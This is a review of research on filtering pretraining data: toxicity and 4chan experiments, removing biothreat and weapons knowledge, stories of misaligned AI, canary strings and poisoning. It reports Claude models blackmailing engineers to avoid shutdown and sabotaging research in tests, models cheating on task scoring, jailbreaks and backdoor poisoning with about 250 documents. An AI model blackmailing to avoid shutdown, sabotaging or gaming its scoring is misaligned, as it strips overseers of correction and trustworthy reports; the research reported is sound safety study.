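Filters that reduced toxic output also made models worse at recognising toxicity. This matters for a model that moderates comments, and it could matter for any model that has to notice when a request or its own answer is becoming abusive.

The losses were small except with the strictest filter, which cut recognition of toxic text by 5.2%. They might have been larger without the labelled examples, which exposed every model to thousands of toxic sentences before testing. Longpre and colleagues nevertheless advise developers to prioritise recognition during pretraining and to curb toxic output afterwards, because other methods for curbing it already exist.

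That advice depends on post-training, the further training that turns a model into a usable assistant. Filtering helps if post-training works equally well on every model, because the filtered model starts out less toxic. But if post-training works much better on a model that has seen toxic text, the filtered model could end up more toxic.

### What happens after steering a model trained on 4chan

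In the 4chan experiment introduced earlier, Li and colleagues added forum posts to C4 in steps of five percentage points, up to 25%, and trained two models on each mix. Read in reverse, going from the most 4chan data to none, the experiment shows what happens when a list bans a single, extremely toxic source.

The scores given earlier came from prompts about minorities. The researchers also used 3,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, with the following results on a scale from 0 to 100.

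| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity without 4chan | Toxicity with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Training on example answers | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Banning the forum lowers toxicity if nobody treats the model afterwards, and raises it after every treatment in the table.

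When a model has seen little toxic text, the direction in its activations that corresponds to toxicity may overlap with the directions for unrelated ideas, so that steering against it damages other abilities. Li and colleagues checked this by using simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the model's activations. The classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate, on average, in a model trained with 25% 4chan text than in one trained without it.

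The steering results look weaker after accounting for how much steering damaged each model's ability to predict ordinary text. Strong steering did considerably more damage to the 4chan model than to the clean one. With medium steering for the 4chan model and strong steering for the clean one, the damage was about equal, and so were their toxicity scores on these openings (14.3 and 13.3). On the prompts about minorities, the 4chan model was still much less toxic (8.2 against 19.8). Preference training caused little damage to either model, so its result is the strongest evidence that banning the forum could backfire.

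Without steering, about four-fifths of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) succeeded against each model. With strong steering, 46% of 200 attacks succeeded against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. The difference is only 15 attacks and could easily be chance.

The design is weakened by the fact that the models with 4chan text also trained on more text overall. Another weakness is that much of the toxic material in C4 had been removed before the experiment. By contrast, a builder who removes one forum from a raw crawl will leave plenty of abuse from other sites, perhaps enough for the model to learn what toxicity is.

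### Filtering, rewriting and labelling

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared excluding harmful pages with ways of keeping the information in them. They scored pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the data. Every model then went through the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. After that, nearly all the requests in their tests failed.

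The differences appeared when the team trained the models a little more on school mathematics problems. Harmless training of this kind can weaken a model's refusals. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded afterwards. From the third row onwards, the training data is the data from the row above plus something more.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All pages | 38.8% |
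| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten versions of pages scored 1 to 3 added | 33.6% |
| Refusals based on pages scored 4 or 5 added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |

The rewritten pages kept the facts but added an explanation of why the material was harmful. For example, a web page with a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.

The team also put a warning marker at random places in harmful text. As the trained model wrote an answer, a program discarded the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the marker. Together with the other changes, this cut the success rate to about 8%, compared with about 30% when the team introduced the marker only during post-training.

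Filtering alone made this model less safe than training on all the data, even though the filtered corpus was cleaner. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. But the difference was only five percentage points, and the filter was extremely strict, dropping even pages with a score of 1. It also judged pages by their content, so the result doesn't show what a list of banned websites would do.

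A year later, several of the same researchers trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, 2026). They trained one model on only safe text and introduced rewritten pages and refusals to the others at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. Before post-training, the model trained on only safe text was the least safe under ordinary text generation. It also answered 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model given the rewritten material from the start.

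This supports rewriting over simple exclusion, but it doesn't confirm that exclusion is worse than doing nothing, because none of these models was trained on the unfiltered data.

Removing harmful text may also fail because a model can work out the missing information. To test this, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, built an artificial world of drugs and their effects. They counted a sentence as harmless if it said that a drug causes heart failure, since a patient might need to know that, but as harmful if it named a drug in answer to the question of how to cause heart failure. They then removed every harmful sentence and trained a small model, with 135 million parameters, on the rest.

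The model could still reverse what it had learned. When the researchers wrote the first word of its answer, 30.6% of harmful requests succeeded, and after further harmless training, 43.2% did. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought both figures close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Rewriting the harmful sentences as warnings did worse than removing them. The figures were then 43.0% and 62.0%.

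Li, Tang and colleagues got the best balance by removing the harmful sentences and inserting short safety judgements throughout the remaining text. Success rates fell to 7.6% and 2.2% with no loss of accuracy. Models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained with the same method on real web pages, resisted attacks on their prompts and answers better than the model from *Safety Pretraining*.

Other researchers are trying to teach models to understand risky text without learning to produce it. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) describes further training for this purpose on toxic Reddit documents with the risky parts marked. The size of the removed pieces may also matter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that models learned refusals poorly when whole documents were removed, but not when individual tokens were.

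### Where excluding harmful text helped

Early work on GPT-2 supports choosing cleaner text. Further training on the least toxic part of OpenWebText more than halved how often GPT-2 continued harmless openings with toxic text. But the model could still produce toxic text when prompted, so Gehman and colleagues were cautious and asked whether a model can ever fully forget what it learned in pretraining. If it can't, that is a reason to exclude the worst text from the start instead of correcting the model later.

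*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports a well-controlled experiment in which filtering worked for small language models. About 3.4% of the sentences in their training corpus were toxic or hateful, and removing them all significantly reduced the models' bias but slightly harmed performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences from another copy of the corpus harmed performance by a similar amount but reduced bias less, so the benefit came from removing toxic text and not just from having less text. Having a larger model rewrite the toxic sentences reduced bias surprisingly little, possibly because the rewriting introduced that model's own biases.

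The comparison in *Safety Pretraining* doesn't include a model trained on an equally small random sample of pages, so it's hard to tell whether the filtered model did worse because its training data contained no harmful text or because filtering also removed so much other text.

Image generators also seem to benefit from exclusion. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that models with up to 3.6 billion parameters produced unsafe pictures more often as the unsafe share of their training images rose, while filtering barely reduced quality. Some unsafe output remained even with no unsafe images in the data. Part of it apparently came from the separate component that interprets the user's text, because using a safer version reduced the remaining rate to 9.6%. Later fine-tuning, which takes place before people would normally use the model, raised the rate by 9.4 percentage points and undid much of the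 benefit.

### Whether larger models would behave the same way

Nobody seems to have repeated the source-removal experiment with larger language models. The 2026 experiments by Sam and colleagues and by Li, Tang and colleagues used models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and they varied the training data by document or sentence, not by source.

Developers combine exclusion with post-training. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes filtering sexual material out of the pretraining data, then training a separate model for safety and transferring what it learned to the final model. For such a system, toxicity right after pretraining matters less than how the finished model behaves.

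Larger models may need less exposure to learn what toxicity is. In the experiments with invented biographies described earlier, larger models began to learn the facts when the biographies made up a smaller share of the data. If toxicity works the same way, a large model could learn to recognise it from the small amount of toxic text that any real list misses, and exclusion would do less to weaken later safety training. This is a guess, since those experiments tested memory for facts. Researchers could check it by repeating the 4chan experiment at several model sizes. About 10% forum text worked best for a model with one billion parameters, and if the guess is right, the best share should be smaller for larger models.

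## Can source lists keep dangerous knowledge or stories of misaligned AI out of a model?

Developers also filter training data for reasons that have little to do with toxicity. They may want to stop a model from learning facts that could help someone build a weapon, or from absorbing the idea, common in films and forum posts, that AI systems deceive people and seize power.

Filtering has worked well against dangerous knowledge, but researchers tested only filters that screen documents by their content. A list of banned websites would probably do much worse, because the same facts appear on many sites. In one large experiment, removing text about AI led a model to select better behaviour, though adding accounts of well-behaved AI helped far more.

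### Keeping out dangerous biology

Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further and undo its refusals. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by keeping the model from ever learning the dangerous material. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats.

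Their filter has two stages. The first selects any document that contains at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, which a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. In the second, a classifier checks whether each selected document is about the unwanted subject. The team processed more than 400 million documents this way, using less than 1% of the computing power that training required.

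The team mostly used a cruder version for the two main filtered models, though. For the first 500 billion of their 550 billion training tokens, it removed every document that the word list flagged, 8.4% of the total. For the last 50 billion, it did the same for one model but used both stages for the other. The classifier cleared nearly half of the documents flagged in that second stretch, which reduced the removals from 9.4% to 5.0%.

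To test the models, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to bioweapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, where chance is 25%, so they dropped questions that models could guess and made a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering hardly reduced their general knowledge, although EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of the project, mentions slight losses with the stricter filter.

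The team then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on 300 million tokens of biothreat text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards that developers add after pretraining. One of those safeguards quickly stopped working even when the further training used only harmless Wikipedia text.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps isn't many, because anyone who can run 100 steps can easily run thousands. They think attackers would have more trouble finding good training text. The filtered models could still use dangerous facts in the prompt, so filtering offers little protection when a model can search the web.

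### Weapons and medicine

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to score every document and dropped those above a threshold. They replaced them with documents from a larger pool, so the filtered and unfiltered models were trained on the same number of documents.

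The filter lowered the model's accuracy on questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Scores on other subjects didn't fall significantly. This is a modest success, with a model that scored little better than chance on the weapons questions even without the filter.

Another of their filters slightly raised the score on weapons questions. It combined the same classifier with a second check by a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been the best at sorting harmful from harmless documents in an earlier test. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ from the documents in that test, which language models had written. The filter looks like it backfired, but such a small rise may be chance variation between training runs.

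*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes a finer method that removes individual words and phrases. The researchers used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. A small classifier marked each medical token, and the training program hid those tokens from the model.

They measured the effect by estimating how much computing power it would take to train an ordinary model that predicted medical text as badly as the filtered one. For the largest model, this was about 1/7,000 of the power used to train the filtered model. Removing whole documents instead had a weaker effect, with a figure of about 1/30. Both methods worked better as models grew, and both brought scores on two medical exams close to chance.

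Removing whole documents probably works less well because pages on other subjects contain bits of medical information. The paper points out that GPT-2 learned some French from phrases quoted in English pages. A source list is coarser still, since it would also leave in whole medical articles on unlisted sites.

### What a source list would miss and what it would cost

Nobody seems to have tested a source list as a way of removing dangerous knowledge. The closest evidence is Fan and colleagues' experiment with publishers who had opted out, in which adding the blocked medical sites back raised a model's score on biomedical research questions by less than two percentage points. The comparison with the medical filter is rough, because the tests differed and many medical sites hadn't opted out. Still, the small gain suggests that a model can learn most of a subject from the sites that remain.

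Suppose ten pages explain some laboratory technique, and each has an independent 80% chance of being on a listed site. The list then has only an 11% chance of removing all ten, and on average two remain. Those two may be a thesis and a textbook chapter that explain the technique in different words, so deduplication wouldn't match them to the listed pages.

Two pages might be too few for a small model to learn from. The experiments with invented biographies showed that larger models can learn facts that make up a smaller share of their data, so a list that misses some pages may work less well for larger models.

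Banning a source could remove many harmless documents. If a virology journal has published 5,000 papers and 50 of them describe risky methods, banning the journal also removes the other 4,950, many of them useful for making vaccines. The classifier's decisions in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that a word list removes harmless documents too, but such a list keeps papers that contain none of its terms.

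Even so, such a list would be unlikely to backfire. If 1% of the journal's papers are risky, compared with one page in 10,000 across the corpus, the break-even value of d is 0.99 by the formula given earlier. Nearly all of the risky papers would have to reappear elsewhere before their share of the corpus rose. The list would more likely remove a lot of good science while barely reducing the model's knowledge of the risky methods.

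A source list makes more sense for a site devoted to weapon recipes, because blocking it removes little harmless text. It could also catch pages that use slang or code words missing from a list of banned words.

### Why facts may be easier to remove than behaviour

These successes seem to conflict with the experiments in the previous section, where removing harmful text sometimes made a model's later safety training less effective. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the researchers were trying to remove different things. A precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, and a model that never sees them can't easily work it out. A tendency such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge, so a model can pick it up from almost anywhere.

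They found that filtered models from *Safety Pretraining* didn't consistently resist further harmful training better than unfiltered ones. That fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two projects also used different models, filters and tests.

### The idea of self-fulfilling misalignment

A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers don't want. Such AIs are common in science fiction, and researchers who hope to prevent misalignment often write about it. Some worry that training on this text could help make a model misaligned, an idea called self-fulfilling misalignment.

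During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, which includes learning what different kinds of characters usually do. Developers later tell the model that it is an AI assistant. If the AIs in its training data mostly lie to people and resist being switched off, the model may predict that an AI assistant would do the same, and then write or act accordingly.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about misaligned AI, doubts that this matters much in practice. The project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude on invented documents. Some described Claude as often exploiting flaws in how its tasks are scored, and others described it as never doing so. Claude cheated more after training on the first kind, but even simple further training on its behaviour removed most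 of the difference.

The group argues that post-training shapes a model's values far more than pretraining does. Claude, for instance, seems to share its developer's interest in animal welfare, although most people who write online care less about it. The group also argues that any one story is a tiny part of the training data. That is a reasonable defence of publishing another scenario, but it doesn't show that thousands of such stories have no effect.

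### Removing bad examples and adding good ones

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems in difficult situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

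The researchers' blocklist contains words rather than sources. It dropped any document that mentioned terms such as "OpenAI", "Skynet" or "RLHF" (a common method of post-training), or that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills" or "dangerous". The researchers accepted many mistakes so that it would catch all 230 examples of hostile AI or similar beings that they had labelled by hand.

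The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, and the team replaced them with repeats of other documents. Much of the removed text was about science, software, ecology or the military. One removed document was a podcast transcript in which the host advertises a networking course and a guest speculates about war with another intelligent species.

The team wrote 4,174 two-choice questions to test the models. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. Some questions came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the invented documents covered the same situations. The rest came from a textbook, and none of the invented documents were based on those questions.

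The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The models in the last column had gone through post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Accounts of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
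| Accounts of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Text about AI removed, accounts of well-behaved AI added | 4% | 4% | 7% |

Filtering cut misaligned choices by about a third on the article questions and by nearly half on the textbook questions, and some of the benefit remained after post-training. But adding good examples to the unfiltered data worked much better, and also filtering the data made little further difference. When the team added the good examples only at the very end of pretraining, the filtered model made slightly more misaligned choices than the unfiltered one (2.8% against 0.9% on the article questions).

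The benefit of removal may be smaller than it looks, because the unfiltered model's 45% may partly reflect confusion. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. The unfiltered model was also the most likely to favour an answer because of its position. The team asked every question with the answers in both orders, so always picking the first answer would score exactly 50%.

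On a separate personality test, removing text about AI had the opposite effect. Before post-training, the filtered model gave more answers suggesting narcissism, psychopathy or a readiness to manipulate people than the unfiltered model did. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model had learned little about how an AI should behave, so its answers were closer to chance. Post-training removed most of these differences, so the test is weak evidence that filtering backfires.

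Most surprisingly, the model trained on extra accounts of misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than either the unfiltered or the filtered model (third row). The researchers suggest that it had learned to represent bad behaviour clearly, which made the behaviour easier to train away. This resembles the earlier finding about text from 4chan.

But the effect depended on timing. When the team added the accounts of misaligned AI only in the last tenth of pretraining, the model made misaligned choices on 67% of the article questions, and still on 42% after post-training. The team has no good explanation. Each model cost about $35,000 to train, so they couldn't afford to repeat the runs to see how much of the result was chance.

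None of the training mixes protected the models from the effects of harmful training later on. When the team trained four of the models further on subtly harmful medical, financial or sports advice, all four became misaligned on unrelated subjects too.

### What happened with larger models

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI tested the added documents on a more capable model, similar to its o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' accounts of well-behaved AI, another on the same number of accounts of misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason through mathematics, coding and similar problems, but had no safety training.

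On Tice and colleagues' questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps between them. On most conversation tests, the two kinds of documents led to similar results, and neither made the model do worse than it did with no extra documents. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI did better than the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI. When the models worked as agents, for example on impossible coding tasks that gave them an incentive to cheat, their average scores were about the same.

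OpenAI's researchers guess that either kind of document makes a model more aware of how AI can go wrong, so that it learns good behaviour more easily later. If that's right, removing the text could make later training less effective. However, they tested only adding documents, not removing them, and used just one type of document.

Anthropic had better results with a somewhat different method. In fictional tests, its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that this was mostly because post-training had not covered such situations, rather than because it had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. The models therefore fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave.

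One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. Another is that training on invented stories about admirable AIs reduced the bad behaviour, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. A larger set of stories, combined with documents about the principles Claude is meant to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

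This answers only part of the AI Futures Project's case. Even if post-training decides how a model behaves in familiar situations, pretraining may still affect how it behaves in unfamiliar ones.

Anthropic's public explanation went somewhat further than the experiments support. Euronews (2026) quotes its statement that the "original source of the behaviour was internet text that portrays AI as evil". The researchers added stories about good AI but never trained a model without the ones about evil AI, so they can't say how much removing those would have reduced blackmail.

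It isn't clear why the stories worked so well for Anthropic. Tice and colleagues had found that stories about good AIs helped much less than documents that directly described how an AI should act in a crisis. They suggest that too much of their stories was plot and scenery, or that their small models couldn't apply the lessons to such different situations.

Good results on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to conversation. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, had an AI system read post-training data and predict which examples would cause misalignment. Removing those examples improved multiple-choice answers in most cases, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it improved open-ended conversation.

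### Leaving out the AI safety forums

*The case for removing alignment and ML research*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes a source list for this problem. It would leave out LessWrong itself, the related Alignment Forum, other major sites for discussing AI safety, and the machine-learning papers on arXiv. The essay calls this the "sledgehammer approach" and says developers will probably make finer distinctions in practice.

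The proposal is mainly about knowledge, because its author wants to stop a misaligned model from learning how it works inside and how developers try to catch it. *On excluding dangerous information from training* also lists information about AI safety, hacking and biological threats as candidates for removal. Tice and colleagues think filtering may still make sense for details such as how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

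A list that bans only forums would leave a lot of this material in. The LessWrong essay that proposed such a list also appears on its author's own website, as *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023), and the list would miss that copy. Tice and colleagues took their article questions from company and personal blogs, podcasts and *AI 2027*. Banning LessWrong and the Alignment Forum would not remove any of those sources at their own addresses.

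The list would do even less to change how a model predicts AI will behave, because hostile AI also appears in novels, film reviews and news reports. If the forums held 100,000 posts of 3,000 tokens each, banning them would remove 0.3 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 46.5 billion that Tice and colleagues removed from their main training data with a word list.

The essay argues for the list on the grounds that the forums are small, so a model would lose only a tiny fraction of its good training text. That's a fair argument if the aim is to hide a few technical details that appear in few other places, but the forums' small size counts against the list if the aim is to change a model's general picture of AI.

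The forums also contain proposals for preventing misalignment and criticism of theories about it. Suppose 1,000 documents in a corpus discuss how AI systems behave, and 600 portray them as hostile without offering any remedy. If the forums supply 100 of the documents, including 40 of the hostile ones, removing the forums raises the hostile share from 60% to about 62%. The forums could equally have a higher hostile share than average, and removing them would then lower the overall share. When Tice and colleagues labelled 529 documents to test their filter, they found few natural examples of well-behaved AI.

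Losing the criticism could also make a model less able to help with safety research. Many of the invented documents that worked so well describe an AI that considers a harmful action and then rejects it, and a model that has never read about such choices may not recognise one.

Most of this is conjecture. Tice and colleagues tested removing nearly all text about AI, which they identified by its wording. Nobody seems to have left out only the forums, measured how the remaining text portrays AI, or checked whether a model trained without the forums is worse at evading its monitors.

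Another suggestion in the essay is to replace the removed text with false but plausible material about AI safety, to mislead a misaligned model. O'Brien and colleagues tried something similar with biology. They had Claude rewrite dangerous papers with false information and added the rewritten versions to the filtered data. This often raised the model's score on the biothreat questions, undoing some of the filter's benefit. They suspect that the false papers still taught the model enough about the subject to guess better.

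*Frontier AI shops should be filtering and generating AI*, another LessWrong post, argues that companies should both remove bad portrayals of AI and write good ones, since changing the data is cheap compared with training. Current evidence supports writing good portrayals better than it supports removing bad ones.

### Canary strings

An author who wants to keep a document out of training data can add a canary string, a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else. Model developers can then drop every document that contains the string. BIG-bench, a large set of test questions for language models, includes one in its files, and some people who write about AI safety add one to their posts.

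Unlike a source list, a canary string lets developers remove a single post without removing the whole forum. The string also stays in any complete copy of the document, so a filter can catch copies on mirror sites that aren't on the list.

But many copies aren't complete. Authors often put the string at the top or bottom of the page, where a program that extracts the main text may cut it off. Someone who quotes three paragraphs, translates the post or summarises it will usually leave the string out. A builder who splits long documents into pieces before searching for the string may drop only the piece that contains it.

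Deduplication can cause the same problem here as it does with source lists. An unmarked copy can survive whether the builder deduplicates before or after filtering, unless the builder drops every copy of a document when any of them contains the string.

The method also depends on authors adding the string and on builders knowing about it and choosing to honour it. Old novels about murderous robots don't have canary strings, so the method works better for test questions and new research than for popular culture.

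If a model can complete a canary string from its first few characters, the string was almost certainly in its training data. That doesn't prove that the data included any particular document, because many documents can share one string, and people also quote the string when they discuss it.

### Whether a few documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, discussed earlier, reports that about 250 planted documents could give a model a hidden behaviour, however much clean text it was trained on. The researchers saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. If ordinary text worked this way, a list that removed 99% of stories about hostile AI would achieve almost nothing, because thousands would remain.

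Stories about AI probably don't influence a model the way a backdoor does. An attacker can choose a trigger that hardly ever appears in normal text, so almost nothing else in the corpus teaches the model a different response to it. The word "AI" appears in millions of documents that portray it in many different ways, and a new story is only one influence among them. A backdoor also needs to teach only one simple response, whereas stories about AI differ in plot, setting and moral.

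Tice and colleagues' results support this. They added about 7.4 million accounts of misaligned AI, roughly 30,000 times as many documents as the poisoning attack needed. Misaligned choices rose only from 45% to 51% on questions about the same situations, and didn't rise on the textbook questions.

The share of misaligned text doesn't fully explain the results either. Accounts of misaligned AI made up about 1% of the data in the last tenth of pretraining for both the model that scored 51% and the one that scored 67%. The 67% model was trained on far fewer of these accounts in total, because its earlier data contained none.

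*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes a smaller experiment with artificial data. Researchers varied the share of misaligned examples in pretraining, then trained the models to misbehave on one narrow task. The bad behaviour spread further in models that had seen more misaligned examples when the task was hard, but the share made little difference when the task was easy.

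A source list is a poor defence against deliberate poisoning, because an attacker who needs only 250 documents can put each one on a different unlisted site.

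## How can a curator test a list, and what can replace it?

A curator can test a list by building the same corpus once with the list and once without, then comparing the harm in the two versions. Nobody seems to have published such a test for a list of websites, although it would cost little compared with training a large model.

### A limit to work out first

As with GPT-2's list, a private list applied to an old crawl normally raises the share of harmful text only by removing harmless text. To raise that share from 2.0% to 2.1%, a list would have to remove at least 4.8% of the corpus.

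The French list matched only 0.73% of the pages that Penedo and colleagues tested. Even if all the matched pages had been harmless, removing them would have raised a 2% share of harmful pages to only 2.015%. A list that matches so few pages can't noticeably increase that share across a whole corpus, but it could still remove much of the text about one group.

### Building the two versions

Both versions should go through the same extraction, filters and deduplication, with the list applied at the stage where the builder would use it. Random choices, such as which of two copies to keep, should also match. A third version, with as much text removed at random as the list removes, would show how much of any change comes from having less text.

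To apply a website list to a finished dataset, the curator needs every document's web address. According to Elazar and colleagues, C4 and OSCAR include addresses, but the copies of OpenWebText and the Pile that they examined don't, so nobody could apply a list to those copies afterwards. *Common Corpus* (2025), a large collection of openly licensed text, gives each document an identifier that often links to the original, and records the document's collection, licence and date where known.

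A curator can also count how many entries match any page. Gowtham and colleagues look up each page's registered domain in the French list and require an exact match. An entry for forum.example.com would therefore never match, because the program looks up example.com.

The curator then refills both versions to the same size. Large training runs often do this by repeating text. Reflection, for example, had 13.7 trillion unique tokens and trained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion. A small trial can easily miss the effect of this repetition because it has enough text without repeating any. To avoid this, the curator can shrink each source in proportion to the trial, as *Beam Model Technical Report* describes, so that the small model trains on it about as many times as the full model would.

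### Measuring the harm

The curator should compare the harm count, the harm share and the conditional rate for a few subjects chosen in advance, because with enough subjects, at least one will seem to get worse by chance.

A classifier can score every document, but its errors can easily be larger than the list's effect. Suppose 2% of documents are harmful, and the classifier catches them all but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. About a third of its flags are then wrong. If the list changes the mix of subjects so that the classifier flags 1.1% of the harmless documents instead, the measured share of harmful documents rises by about 0.1 percentage points even if the true share stays the same.

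Curators have to check a toxicity classifier on documents from the corpus they plan to filter. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) tried an existing classifier on Common Corpus, which contained many old books and newspapers. The classifier gave higher scores to text with many capital letters and overreacted to words such as "fear" and "army". They trained their own classifier on labels from a language model, but compared those labels with human judgements on only 15 passages, too few to estimate an error rate.

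Hard cases are especially useful in a test. Beam's developers tested text-quality classifiers on a small set of hand-picked pages, including well-written pages on taboo subjects. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, two widely used classifiers scored 0.65 and 0.52, and the company's own scored 0.91. A similar set could show whether a harm classifier's scores depend only on a page's subject.

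A curator should run the final check on pages that weren't used to build the list. Tice and colleagues designed their word list around their 230 labelled examples, so its perfect score on those examples doesn't show how many others it would miss.

### How many documents to read

The number of random documents needed from each version is roughly

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two harm shares. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. For 2.0% and 2.1%, n is about 315,000. At half a minute per document, one person would need over 5,000 hours to read both samples.

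It takes much less work to read only the texts that have no copy left in the version made with the list. If that version contains no new text, the harm share rises exactly when the lost texts had a lower harm share than the corpus as a whole.

In the earlier example, every harmful page had a copy elsewhere, so the 45,000 lost texts were all harmless, and a random sample of 200 would contain nothing harmful. If 2% of the lost texts had been harmful, a sample of that size would contain none only about 2% of the time, so finding none would be good evidence that the harmful share of the corpus had risen. If the list had removed 10% of the corpus, the same rise to 2.1% would mean that 1.1% of the lost texts were harmful, and the curator would have to read about 1,600 of them to detect the rise.

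The same shortcut works for a single subject. In the example where hostile documents about a group rose from 10% to 11.4%, about 570 removed documents and 570 kept ones would be enough.

A rise from 2.0% to 2.1% probably wouldn't change a model noticeably, so the curator should decide beforehand how large a change would matter.

### Searching for copies

To estimate d, the curator can take 1,000 harmful pages that the list removed and search for copies of them in the version made with the list. Only copies that are absent from the version made without the list count. If a mirror is in both versions, the list missed it but still removed one of the two copies.

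If 820 of the pages have new copies, d is about 0.82, with a margin of error of about 0.024. The curator can compare this with the break-even value from the earlier formula. That formula assumes no harmless pages come back, so the curator should also search for copies of a sample of harmless pages.

*Olmo 3* describes finding near-copies in two steps, first grouping likely matches with a quick method called MinHash, then comparing every pair within a group. The curator should also search for shared passages to catch quotations, and should read the matches, because a manifesto quoted in a news report may not be harmful there.

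### Training paired models

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) provides a workable size for this kind of experiment. The team cleaned a web crawl down to 200 billion tokens, selected 29 billion of them in different ways, and trained a one-billion-parameter model on each selection.

Training one model on each version of the data isn't enough to test a list. Gowtham and colleagues trained models with up to 3 billion parameters, but only once at each size. Their largest model scored 32.14% on a general knowledge test, compared with 31.98% for a model trained on a rival corpus. That difference could easily be due to chance.

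The number of runs a curator needs depends on how much the results vary between random seeds, which set a model's starting values and the order of its training text. If the list's effect is twice the standard deviation between seeds, five or six runs per version should be enough. If the effect equals the standard deviation, the curator needs about 17 per version.

Small models also score close to chance on hard tests, so *Olmo 3* measured how well they predict the text of correct answers, which changes more smoothly than the number they get right. A curator could similarly measure how well each model predicts unseen hostile and harmless text about the same group. The models should then go through the same post-training and be tested again, since the 4chan experiment showed that post-training can reverse the result.

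Tests of general ability can't replace tests for harm. Gowtham and colleagues dropped C4's list of banned words and added rules that cut single lines instead of whole pages. They kept 27.2 billion tokens instead of 21.0 billion, and the resulting model scored better on their tests, which covered only knowledge and reasoning. But none of the line rules they list targets obscene words, so the new corpus may contain more explicit text that no one has noticed.

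### Telling backfire from leakage

| Result | What the curator finds |
|---|---|
| Success | Harm count, share and conditional rates all fall, few harmful texts survive as copies, and the models behave no worse |
| Leakage | The harm falls less than expected or not at all, because many harmful texts survive as copies |
| Backfire in the corpus | The count, share or a conditional rate is higher with the list, by more than the margin of error |
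| Backfire in the model | Models trained with the list behave worse across several seeds, after normal post-training |
| No clear result | The differences are within the margin of error |

A list can reduce harm overall but increase it on one subject, and the curator should then report both results. If the harm rises only after the removed text is replaced, the replacement text may be the cause. Using cleaner replacement text would show whether it is.

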